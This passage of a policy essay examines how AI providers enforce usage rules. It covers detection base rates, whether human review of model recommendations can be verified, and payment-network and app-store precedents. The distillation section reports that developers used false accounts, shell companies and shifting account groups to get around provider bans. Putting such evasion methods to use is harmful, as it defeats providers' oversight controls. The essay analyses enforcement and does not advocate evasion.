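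The studio also used other companies' models for parts of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly warns that a single operation may use several AI models, so each provider sees only part of it. Providers can share information with one another, as Anthropic did in the studio's case.

Banned users often return. OpenAI exposed a Russian-origin influence operation called Stop News in October 2024 and banned it again a year later, according to its report *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the company banned the existing accounts of a scam network in Cambodia this summer and also blocked new registrations.

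All these cases come from the providers, which choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its own cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Its September report covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to conventional weapons, but does not include failures to have a person review a decision. Anthropic either has not looked for such failures, has not found any, or does not consider them interesting enough to publish.

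### Ownership limits and distillation

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. Its restrictions had previously depended only on customers' location, so a Chinese group's subsidiary could sign up from a supported country such as Singapore.

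An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a location rule, because an internet address doesn't show who owns a company. Anthropic can ask a business customer who owns it, but it cannot force a company registry or a parent company abroad to provide records. Anthropic alleges in its threat report that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The rule probably works much better on multinationals with compliance departments than on companies willing to hide their owners.

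The same report accuses seven Chinese AI developers of using false accounts or intermediaries to collect Claude's answers for distillation into their own models. Anthropic gives these totals for five of them, where an exchange is one request and its answer:

| Developer | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
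| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. If they are roughly right, its investigators are good at working out who is behind a group of false accounts, but its controls did not stop Alibaba from obtaining 151 million answers in three months. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which might not look strange for a busy software company. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

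Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with the data of a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. Anthropic's usage policy nominally covered these people, but they could not have followed its rules because they didn't know they were using Claude.

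Anthropic has a strong incentive to look for distillation, which helps its competitors and breaks its regional rules. A customer that skips a required human review does Anthropic no direct harm and generates no unusual traffic. Anthropic is therefore likely to be better at detecting distillation than it would be at detecting skipped reviews with the same methods.

### Why most alarms can be false

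Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if violations are rare. A hypothetical provider might have 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are breaking a particular rule. If its detector catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other accounts, it will flag 900 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so only about one in twelve flags will be right.

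The result depends heavily on how common the violation is and how many accounts the provider has to search. These variations are also hypothetical, and the detector catches 90 per cent of violators in each:

| Situation | Accounts searched | Violators | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | About 10,000 | 8% |
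| Better detector | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Common violation | 10 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| Search limited to relevant customers | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 19 | 98% |

Automatic bans are easiest to defend for common abuses, such as mass-produced accounts. If a provider banned everyone it suspected of a rare violation, it would cut off about ten honest customers for every guilty one. Klyman warned in 2024 that scrupulous enforcement can keep out researchers and limit beneficial uses, and mistaken bans may be one reason.

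Human review can solve much of this problem at a cost a large provider can afford. At half an hour per flag, investigators would need about 5,450 hours to check all 10,900 flags in the original example, or roughly three people working for a year. But human review only helps if the investigator can tell from the account whether the customer broke the rule. This is often possible with malware, but rarely with a skipped review.

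The last row of the table is the best argument for asking customers what they are building. If the provider knows which 20,000 accounts make decisions about benefits, loans or jobs, it can search only those, and nearly all its flags will be right. OpenAI gave up much of this information when it stopped registering applications. Restoring a simple register, without the wait for approval, might improve enforcement of the oversight rules more than a better classifier would.

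### Data that would settle the question

Providers could answer some of the open questions from their existing records. They could break down bans by the rule broken, by type of customer and by whether a classifier, an investigator or an outside tip led to the ban. They could also publish how long violators had been active before they lost access, and how many came back. The European Union already requires some of this reporting, but Anthropic's reports under the Digital Services Act cover only certain features of its Claude.ai app, so they would not cover the housing-benefit firm, which uses the API.

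Outsiders would have to measure the errors. An auditor could re-examine a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and estimate how many bans were mistaken. Missed violations are harder to estimate. If one account in 10,000 is breaking a rule, as in the hypothetical example, an auditor who checked 10,000 random accounts would expect to find only one.

As a more practical test, the auditor could set up 100 fictitious businesses that violate the provider's policies, with the provider's permission but without its enforcement team's knowledge. Some would have false owners, and others would reject loan applicants without human review. The auditor would then record how many the provider caught and how long it took. Running the same test on several providers would also show whether a customer banned by one could sign up with another.

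## Whether a provider can tell that a human is overseeing the system

A provider usually can't see what happens to a case after its model returns an answer. The human review that Anthropic and OpenAI require happens later, in the customer's office and often in the customer's software. A provider can therefore have excellent classifiers and investigators and still not know whether anybody read a recommendation before acting on it.

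### Why compliance and violation look alike

When someone asks Claude to write ransomware, the violation is visible in the request and in the code Claude returns. Some cases are less clear, because Anthropic allows security testing on systems whose owner has agreed to it, and the code doesn't show whether the owner agreed. Even then, the provider can examine the request and the code.

Suppose instead that two cities use the housing-benefit tool. In one, a caseworker spends ten minutes on each file, checks the ranking against the applicant's documents and changes about one in twenty. In the other, a caseworker selects all the day's rankings and clicks "approve". Both cities send similar requests and get similar answers. If their traffic is identical, the provider can't use it to tell which city is careful. If the provider thought, before looking at the traffic, that 20 per cent of its customers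 skipped reviews, it should still think so afterwards.

Requests that arrive faster than staff could read them are suspicious, but a city may run its files through the model overnight and have staff read the results over the next month. To tell whether staff reviewed the results first, the provider would need to know when the decisions took effect and how many people worked on them.

### What a meaningful review requires

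In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stressed human discretion. Only seven required "meaningful" oversight. None of those seven defined it precisely, but they had three components in common: reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it reaches its results, and weigh all relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

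*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the condition that overriding the system must not damage a reviewer's career when managers measure throughput. Anthropic's policy requires competence and authority but doesn't mention workload or targets. A caseworker may have full formal authority to override the system but work for a manager who expects 200 files a day.

### How people respond to wrong advice

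The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how such reviewers might behave by giving 528 people a total of 1,526 hiring scenarios, each with five résumés from which to pick three. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

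The main candidates were about equally qualified, so a participant had little reason to reject any particular recommendation. The bias was visible only across many cases, so even a careful reviewer who sees one file at a time may miss it.

Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by European Commission researchers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from an AI that used both. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed biased advice as often as fair advice, in 55 per cent of cases, though this was not far above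 the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Training and experience help people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9 per cent on average, against 73.3 per cent for those who got wrong advice in three of the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7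 to 19.8 per cent.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) summarises their three experiments, in which more than 1,300 people solved reasoning problems. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to be confidently wrong on some questions. These people were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In one experiment, the 359 participants followed wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

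*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had more encouraging results. It compared West Point cadets with the general public and recorded people following wrong AI advice in only 9.0 per cent of the public sample and 3.9 per cent of the cadet sample. The tasks, and probably the ways of counting, differ too much for a direct comparison with Shaw and Nave, but deference clearly depends on who is reviewing and what they are asked to do.

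Ben Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security. He seems right to me about the false sense of security, but his claim about reliability needs some qualification. Even in the mammogram study, very experienced readers got nearly half the cases right when the advice was wrong. If a rule gets people to do real reviews, they will catch some errors, but a provider can't assume that those reviews are happening.

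### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Human review at the American health insurer Cigna appears to have been nominal on a large scale. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of a system called PxDx, which compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

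All 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours at that speed. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 150 doctors full-time for those two months. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors who presumably could have overturned a denial. If an insurer ran a similar process on Claude, it would formally meet all of Anthropic's requirement except the word "meaningfully". The insurer might even argue that Anthropic's exemption for fixed rules applied.

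The evidence came from spreadsheets and former employees, sources a software supplier would not normally have access to. Even patients who sue have trouble getting such evidence. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a case against Cigna proceed. According to Mondaq, the health plan's terms required a "medical director" to decide whether care was necessary. Courthouse News notes that the ruling tested only whether the allegations were plausible, and the judge dismissed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through the algorithm. But courts can compel disclosure. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a similar suit has forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information.

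### Attestations and approval steps

The easiest remedy, requiring only a few hours of staff time, is a signed attestation in which a manager states every few months that a qualified person reviewed each recommendation. It proves only that the manager made the statement, although a false one would strengthen the provider's case for breach of contract. Cigna might have been able to sign one truthfully, since a doctor did approve each denial. In their usage policies, Anthropic and OpenAI don't ask for attestations beyond the customer's acceptance of the terms.

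A provider can do more when the model works as an agent inside the provider's own software. The software could let the agent draft a refusal letter but block it from sending the letter until a named person approves. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already pause for approval before running a command, though users can turn many of these pauses off. An approval step proves that somebody with the reviewer's login clicked, but not that they read anything. It can also record how long the file was open, so a 1.2-second review would stand out. The step slows the work down, which is a problem for customers who bought an agent to save time. It also wouldn't cover the housing-benefit firm, which builds its own software on the API. Anthropic simply makes such customers responsible for what their agents do.

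Better design could make a reviewer's click better evidence of oversight. Ben Green sees some promise in asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the model's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Overriding a recommendation should therefore be as easy as accepting it.

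The software could also plant cases with deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. If a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent and one who approves everything catches none, ten planted cases would almost always be enough to tell them apart. I think this is the most promising check because it measures whether the review works. It would take up reviewers' time, and the software would have to withdraw every planted case before it affected a real applicant. Neither company's usage policy requires anything similar.

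### Logs, inspections and liability

Customers could keep a log of each recommendation, who reviewed it, for how long and what they decided. An auditor could compare the log with the provider's own record of requests, and any recommendation without a matching review would probably be a violation. The provider's record is useful here because the customer can't hide requests from the company that answered them. The log could still be false, however, and sharing it might expose medical or financial records. Customers would also have to pay for storage and auditors.

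Auditors would also need to interpret override rates carefully. Ben Green notes that some European guidance treats near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But reviewers should almost always agree with a very accurate model, and a quota of overrides would encourage them to change good decisions. OpenAI lists audit logs among the extra safeguards it may use in high-risk government deployments. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require customers to keep a log of reviews.

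On-site inspection gives better evidence about the human overseers' authority and time. An inspector can interview caseworkers privately, look at their targets and watch them handle files, although people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. Inspection is the most expensive option. If each visit took two inspectors three days, visiting 20,000 customers once would take 120,000 working days, or more than 500 people working for a year. Neither company's usage policy gives it the right to enter a customer's premises. For government customers, OpenAI expects public officials with suitable authority and access to provide the oversight.

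Making reviewers liable gives them a reason to review properly, though it doesn't prove that any particular review was done properly. Under Anthropic's policy, the qualified person already "remains responsible" for the result. But a caseworker who never agreed to the policy may have no obligation to Anthropic, and the policy gives the applicant no right to sue. A statute or a professional licensing body could impose real penalties.

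Incentives have some effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which PsyPost describes, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. But people still failed to reject most of the wrong advice, and caseworkers seldom learn quickly that they were wrong. Ben Green also warns that blaming reviewers protects the people who chose the system. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At Cigna, penalising only the doctors would leave in place the monthly scorecards that tracked how many cases they cleared.

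### Comparison with treaty inspections

Treaties can give states a right of entry that providers lack. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. No state used this power in the convention's first 25 years, but inspectors also make routine visits, during which they can take samples.

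A careless human review leaves no evidence for a provider to sample. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same difficulty, since a drone that needs a soldier's approval and one that doesn't may have identical hardware, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left. The difficulty of observing human oversight is therefore a weak reason to prefer a weapons treaty to provider rules. It is a much stronger reason to prefer a national regulator for benefits or insurance, because the regulator could get the evidence that a provider lacks.

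### What a provider could enforce

A provider's main power is to withhold access, so it can best enforce conditions that it can check before granting access or build into its own software. Ben Green proposes that government agencies show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then get public approval. A provider could require similar evidence from its customers. For example, it could ask an insurer to have its reviewers check 200 old claims, including some with wrong recommendations, and refuse access for claims decisions if the reviewers missed too many of the errors.

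| Requirement | Possible check | Could a provider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action by the provider's own agent | The software blocks the action until then | Yes |
| Equipment stops when its operator intervenes | A test of the equipment | Yes, if it pays for testing or accepts a certificate |
| Every recommendation has a recorded review | Comparison of the customer's log with the provider's | Yes, if the contract gives access to the log |
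| Reviewers catch serious errors | Planted cases or a trial before access | Partly, since staff may relax after a trial |
| Reviewers have enough time and freedom to disagree | Interviews and inspection | Mostly a request |
| A commander exercises real judgement before an attack | Military records, usually secret | A request |

Military customers are the hardest to check. OpenAI accepts that its visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments, where it would rely on government overseers. If the government wants fewer limits on its weapons, its overseers may have little reason to report a hurried approval to OpenAI.

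## What payment networks have enforced by contract

An online shop that sells to people in Western countries can hardly operate without Visa and Mastercard. Both companies have used that dependence to impose rules on shops worldwide about counterfeit goods, data security and pornography. This is the closest precedent for a few AI companies setting conditions on everyone's use of AI. Visa and Mastercard helped shut down much of a trade in pirated software, and they also cut off donations to a publisher that no court had convicted of anything.

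### How a rule reaches the merchant

A card payment involves five parties: the shopper, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant's bank and the merchant. Visa normally has a contract with the merchant's bank but not with the merchant. The bank passes Visa's rules on through its own contract with the merchant, much as a software firm passes an AI provider's usage policy on to a city that buys its software.

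When an online pharmacy sells counterfeit Viagra to Americans, the drug's manufacturer can order a packet with a test card, see from the payment record which bank took the money, and complain to Visa. Krebs on Security (2012) describes the rest of the process. The banks' contracts with the networks forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, so Visa warns the pharmacy's bank and tells it what fines it could face. The bank investigates and may contest the complaint. If it doesn't contest the complaint, it must prevent further sales of this kind or pay escalating fines.

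Everyone in the payment chain has money at risk. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* that a bank that keeps breaking the rules can lose the right to open merchant accounts, and that it must cover refunds if a merchant disappears. Banks that accept risky merchants therefore commonly hold back 10 per cent of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant accused of a crime can lose all the money held back. The software firm in the housing-benefit example has much less at stake in what its cities do, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires a deposit or sets fines.

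Visa tightened the system in June 2011. It classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. The US government had also helped to build the system. In 2010 the White House's intellectual property coordinator took part in negotiations that made it easier for brand owners to get merchants' accounts closed.

### Pirated software and counterfeit pills

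According to McCoy and colleagues, some of the same researchers found in 2011 that three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods advertised in their sample of spam. The researchers bought from only some of the sites and assumed that all the shops run by one operation used the same bank, which their purchases largely confirmed. Banks looked like the weak point of the business because they were hard to replace. A seller who lost a web address could get another within minutes for a few dollars, but a new merchant account took days or weeks.

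*Priceless* tested whether closing the accounts actually hurt the sellers. Over more than two years the researchers attempted 676 purchases from 40 sales operations, 25 dealing in drugs and 15 in pirated software, and 429 went through. They compared the results with the dates of about 170 complaints from brand owners. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same operation:

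| Next purchase after an account disappeared | Accounts with a complaint (48) | Accounts without one (185) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld funds. But the share of operations that stopped taking payments altogether was almost the same with or without a complaint. The results differed more within each of the two trades. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among drug sellers, the same was true of 4 of the 32 accounts with complaints and 26 of the 141 without, so complaints do not seem to have stopped more of them. These numbers are small, and some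 sellers may still have been taking payments but recognised the researchers and refused their orders.

The software result is more convincing because the sellers described what was happening. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, dates Microsoft's first complaints to November 2011. That month one operation told the people who advertised its shops that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such operations had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the closures to Microsoft's persistence. Microsoft complained about every seller and followed each one to its next bank, until even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to take them. The complaints may not be the only cause, because one of the four banks that had served the trade was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis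 at about the same time.

Some sellers found ways around the rules. Two software operations removed the complaining company's products, continued to sell other companies' software and kept their banks. Drug sellers began to disguise their transactions. In 2010 close to 90 per cent carried the correct code for a pharmacy, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

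Sellers also tried to keep investigators out by phoning new customers or asking for a copy of their driving licence. This drove away real customers too, and one advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were being completed. According to McCoy (2016), rogue payment processors were by then sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. Sellers who could no longer take cards at all tried Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, mostly without success, because shoppers wanted to pay by card.

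### The card industry's security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a better comparison for human oversight, because it governs what a company does internally every day. It applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data and has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over the internet and regularly testing systems for weaknesses. PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* states that the industry council that writes the standard takes no part in enforcing it. The standard is enforced through contracts between networks, banks and merchants. Large merchants need a formal assessment every year, while many smaller ones assess themselves.

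Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) measures compliance between annual assessments, using draft reports from interim checks that assessors carry out some months before the final assessment. In 2023 only 14.3 per cent of organisations had every required control in place at the interim check, compared with 55.4 per cent in 2016. Nearly all of them had passed an earlier assessment, so many companies evidently put every control in place for the assessor and then let at least one lapse.

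The headline figure sounds worse than it is, because missing a single control counts as a failure. The average organisation was missing only 4.5 per cent of its controls in 2023, down from 5.8 per cent in 2016. Verizon also thinks that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023. The sample was small as well. The published percentages fit a group of 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant, so a few different results would have changed the figure noticeably.

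Compliance also varied with the kind of work a requirement involved. About 90 per cent of organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, but only 48 per cent fully met the one on regular security testing, which for a decade has been the hardest to sustain. Encryption mostly keeps working once it is set up, whereas testing depends on people repeating a tedious job. Reviewing a model's recommendations is more like testing, so an AI provider that audited its customers once a year should expect some of them to skip reviews between audits. Judging by the payment figures, though, audits could still get most customers to do most of what the contract requires.

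### WikiLeaks, Pornhub and adult games

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to it. American officials had condemned the release, but no court had ruled against WikiLeaks. The organisation later estimated that the blockade had cost it 95 per cent of its revenue. Some donations moved to Bitcoin and to foundations that collected money on its behalf, and WikiLeaks kept publishing.

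The main legal victory against the payment blockade of WikiLeaks came in Iceland. DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, had a contract with Valitor, an Icelandic payment company that partnered with Visa. Valitor ended the contract in July 2011 and DataCell sued. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Valitor had broken the contract and had to restore the service or pay 800,000 krónur a day, then a little under $7,000. A Reykjavik court awarded damages of 1.2 billion krónur in 2019. The 2013 judgment bound Valitor but not Visa or Mastercard, and it came more than two years after the blockade began. A customer of an AI provider might find it harder to win a similar case, because Anthropic's commercial terms expressly allow the company to suspend an account on reasonable suspicion.

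The networks had a stronger case against Pornhub. In December 2020 a *New York Times* column described videos of child sexual abuse on the site, and within a week Visa and Mastercard had blocked their cards there. Pornhub then removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. In 2021 Mastercard required banks to make sure that all adult sites check the age, identity and consent of the people shown, which few legislatures had demanded. Pornhub survived on advertising and other payment methods, while performers who had sold their own videos lawfully lost income from card sales.

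In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold video games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns the game shop Steam, removed many adult games and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from its search and browsing pages. It began to restore free ones about a week later.

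Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because the bank or processor that might pay the fine reads a network's vague rule cautiously, and the store then removes more than anyone asked for. A developer whose lawful game is removed has no obvious place to appeal.

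Fines make intermediaries careful, which helps when the rule is clear and the goods are plainly counterfeit. When the rule is vague, such as one against damaging a brand, fines encourage intermediaries to drop anything doubtful. If an AI provider fined software firms for lacking "meaningful" human review without defining the term, some firms would probably stop selling to benefit offices.

### Russia and the Mir system

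On 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard announced that they were suspending their Russian operations. This went further than sanctions then required. Cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. But Russians could still use their cards in local shops, because those payments no longer passed through the companies' networks.

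Russia had been preparing to lose Visa and Mastercard since 2014, when the two companies cut off several of its banks after US sanctions over Crimea. That year the government set up a national card system under the central bank, and from 2015 the system processed domestic payments on all cards, including those with a Visa or Mastercard logo. Banks began issuing Mir-branded cards at the end of 2015. To create demand for them, the state then required public employees and pensioners to be paid on Mir cards. Mir handled roughly a quarter of domestic card spending before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and more than half by the end of 2023.

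Mir was much less successful abroad. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting the cards in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned that dealing with Mir's operator could help Russia evade sanctions, and the United States sanctioned the operator in 2024. So the networks' withdrawal made travel and foreign purchases harder for Russians but did not stop everyday payments inside Russia.

After the small cutoff in 2014, Russia had eight years to prepare for the large one. AI providers face the same problem if they enforce their rules on governments gradually, because with each ban other governments see why they might want their own model. Such a model might be a better substitute than Mir. A payment card works only where shops and banks accept it, but an army that has built or obtained a good enough model can use it without anyone else's cooperation.

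### Washington's order against debanking

"Debanking" means closing a customer's account, or refusing to open one, because the bank considers the customer risky. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it calls politicized or unlawful debanking. According to Cooley's *Executive Order Guarantees Efforts Against Debanking Will Continue* (2025), the definition covers restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or lawful business activities that the provider disagrees with.

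According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order tells federal banking regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. Banks could previously cite this risk when they dropped a customer whose business was legal but embarrassing. The Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices* explains that regulators must also look for past or current policies that encouraged refusing such customers, and can impose fines or consent decrees.

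The order is aimed mainly at banks, but in March 2026 the FTC extended the campaign to other companies when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He warned that refusing payment services over political or religious views may break the law against unfair or deceptive practices (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, 2026). The letters also cover helping other companies refuse service on those grounds (ABA Banking Journal, *FTC issues ‘debanking’ warnings to payment companies*, 2026). This matters for a network like Visa because it rarely closes a merchant's account itself.

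The extent of political debanking is disputed. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reports that banks have vehemently denied the administration's accusations. But in its letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) cites an Associated Press report that JPMorgan had conceded closing Trump's accounts after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The letter is a warning, not a finding that anyone broke the law, and none of the four companies had been accused in court.

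The White House helped to get merchants cut off in 2010, but fifteen years later it was threatening banks that cut off merchants it thought they should serve. If regulators read "lawful business activities" literally, the order could protect the seller of a legal adult game as well as a church or a gun shop. Much would depend on why the bank refused. A bank that disapproves of a game can usually also point to a risk of refunds or fines, and regulators would have to work out which reason mattered. The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes rests on a similar idea, that a supplier of something essential should not restrict what customers may lawfully do with it.

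### How much carries over to AI

The number of suppliers matters less than whether they act together. PayPal stopped serving Pornhub in November 2019, but the site kept accepting videos from unverified users for another year. It changed its rules while Visa and Mastercard were both reviewing their ties to it, although a newspaper column about the site also played a part. There are few frontier AI providers, but they have no common rulebook like the card networks' security standard, so a customer who loses access to one can try another.

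Breaches of the payment rules on counterfeits were also cheap to prove, because a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars showed what a shop was selling and which bank took the money. A test application for housing benefit would not show whether a caseworker had read the file, so a provider would need something closer to the security standard's audits, which cost more and find many lapses.

Customers can replace an AI provider more easily than merchants could replace the card networks. Pill sellers could accept Bitcoin but couldn't make their customers use it, and moving a whole country's payments to another system took a state. A company can switch AI models using only its own engineers. A provider would therefore probably achieve less than the networks did against pirated software, except with customers who need something that only the best models can do.

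The networks were in the strongest position when their rule matched a law. Sellers of pirated software were trading illegally, so they could hardly sue to get their bank accounts back, whereas DataCell sued and won. A provider that requires human review would be in a similarly strong position where the law also requires it. Where a legislature has allowed fully automated decisions, a customer who was cut off would have a better claim to sympathy and perhaps, if the American order is a guide, to a regulator's help.

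As in the card system, AI providers could ask firms that sell tools for high-stakes decisions to leave a deposit, and keep part of it if an audit found that a firm's customers were skipping reviews. They could do this without waiting for a law. In the housing-benefit example, the software firm would then have a reason to ask each city how many caseworkers it has and how long they spend on a file. The provider would need to define what counts as a review and let the firm contest a penalty before someone outside the provider. Otherwise, firms might drop lawful customers to be safe, as itch.io did.

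## What app stores and cloud hosts have enforced by contract

A card network mostly acts after a merchant has made a forbidden sale. Apple and Google can sometimes prevent a forbidden act, because they write both the operating system on nearly every smartphone and the contract that app developers accept. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft look more like AI providers. They run customers' software on their own computers and can switch it off, but they generally don't inspect what it does.

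### Apple's limit on tracking

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that any app could once read unless the user had turned it off. If a shopping app and a running app sent the number to the same advertising company, the company could tell that the same person used both. In April 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask the user's permission, a policy it calls App Tracking Transparency. When a user refuses, the phone gives the app a row of zeros. Apple also forbids developers to identify a phone in other ways, such as by combining its model, language and network into a "fingerprint", but the phone doesn't block these methods.

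In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared versions of 1,685 apps from before and after the change. They ran each version for 30 seconds without touching the screen and recorded what it sent. The newer versions ran on a phone set to refuse tracking.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
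| Average number of tracking companies' web domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

(A tracking library is ready-made code from an advertising or analytics company that a developer adds to an app.)

The zero is partly a result of the test, since some real users agree to be tracked. But *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 17 per cent of users had agreed by March 2022. British and EU law already required consent for most tracking of this kind, and many apps ignored it. Kollnig and colleagues were worried that one company seemed to have changed more in practice than regulators had in years of work.

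Apple's ban on fingerprinting was less effective. Nine apps obtained a shared identifier from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which computed it on its own servers from details of the phone. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. In February 2022 some of the apps were still doing this, and others had added encryption that hid what they were sending. About ten apps tested on a newer version of the operating system did not do it, so Apple may have fixed the problem there. Apple can control what data the phone provides but not what happens on Umeng's servers. AI providers that require human review similarly cannot control whether customers carry it out.

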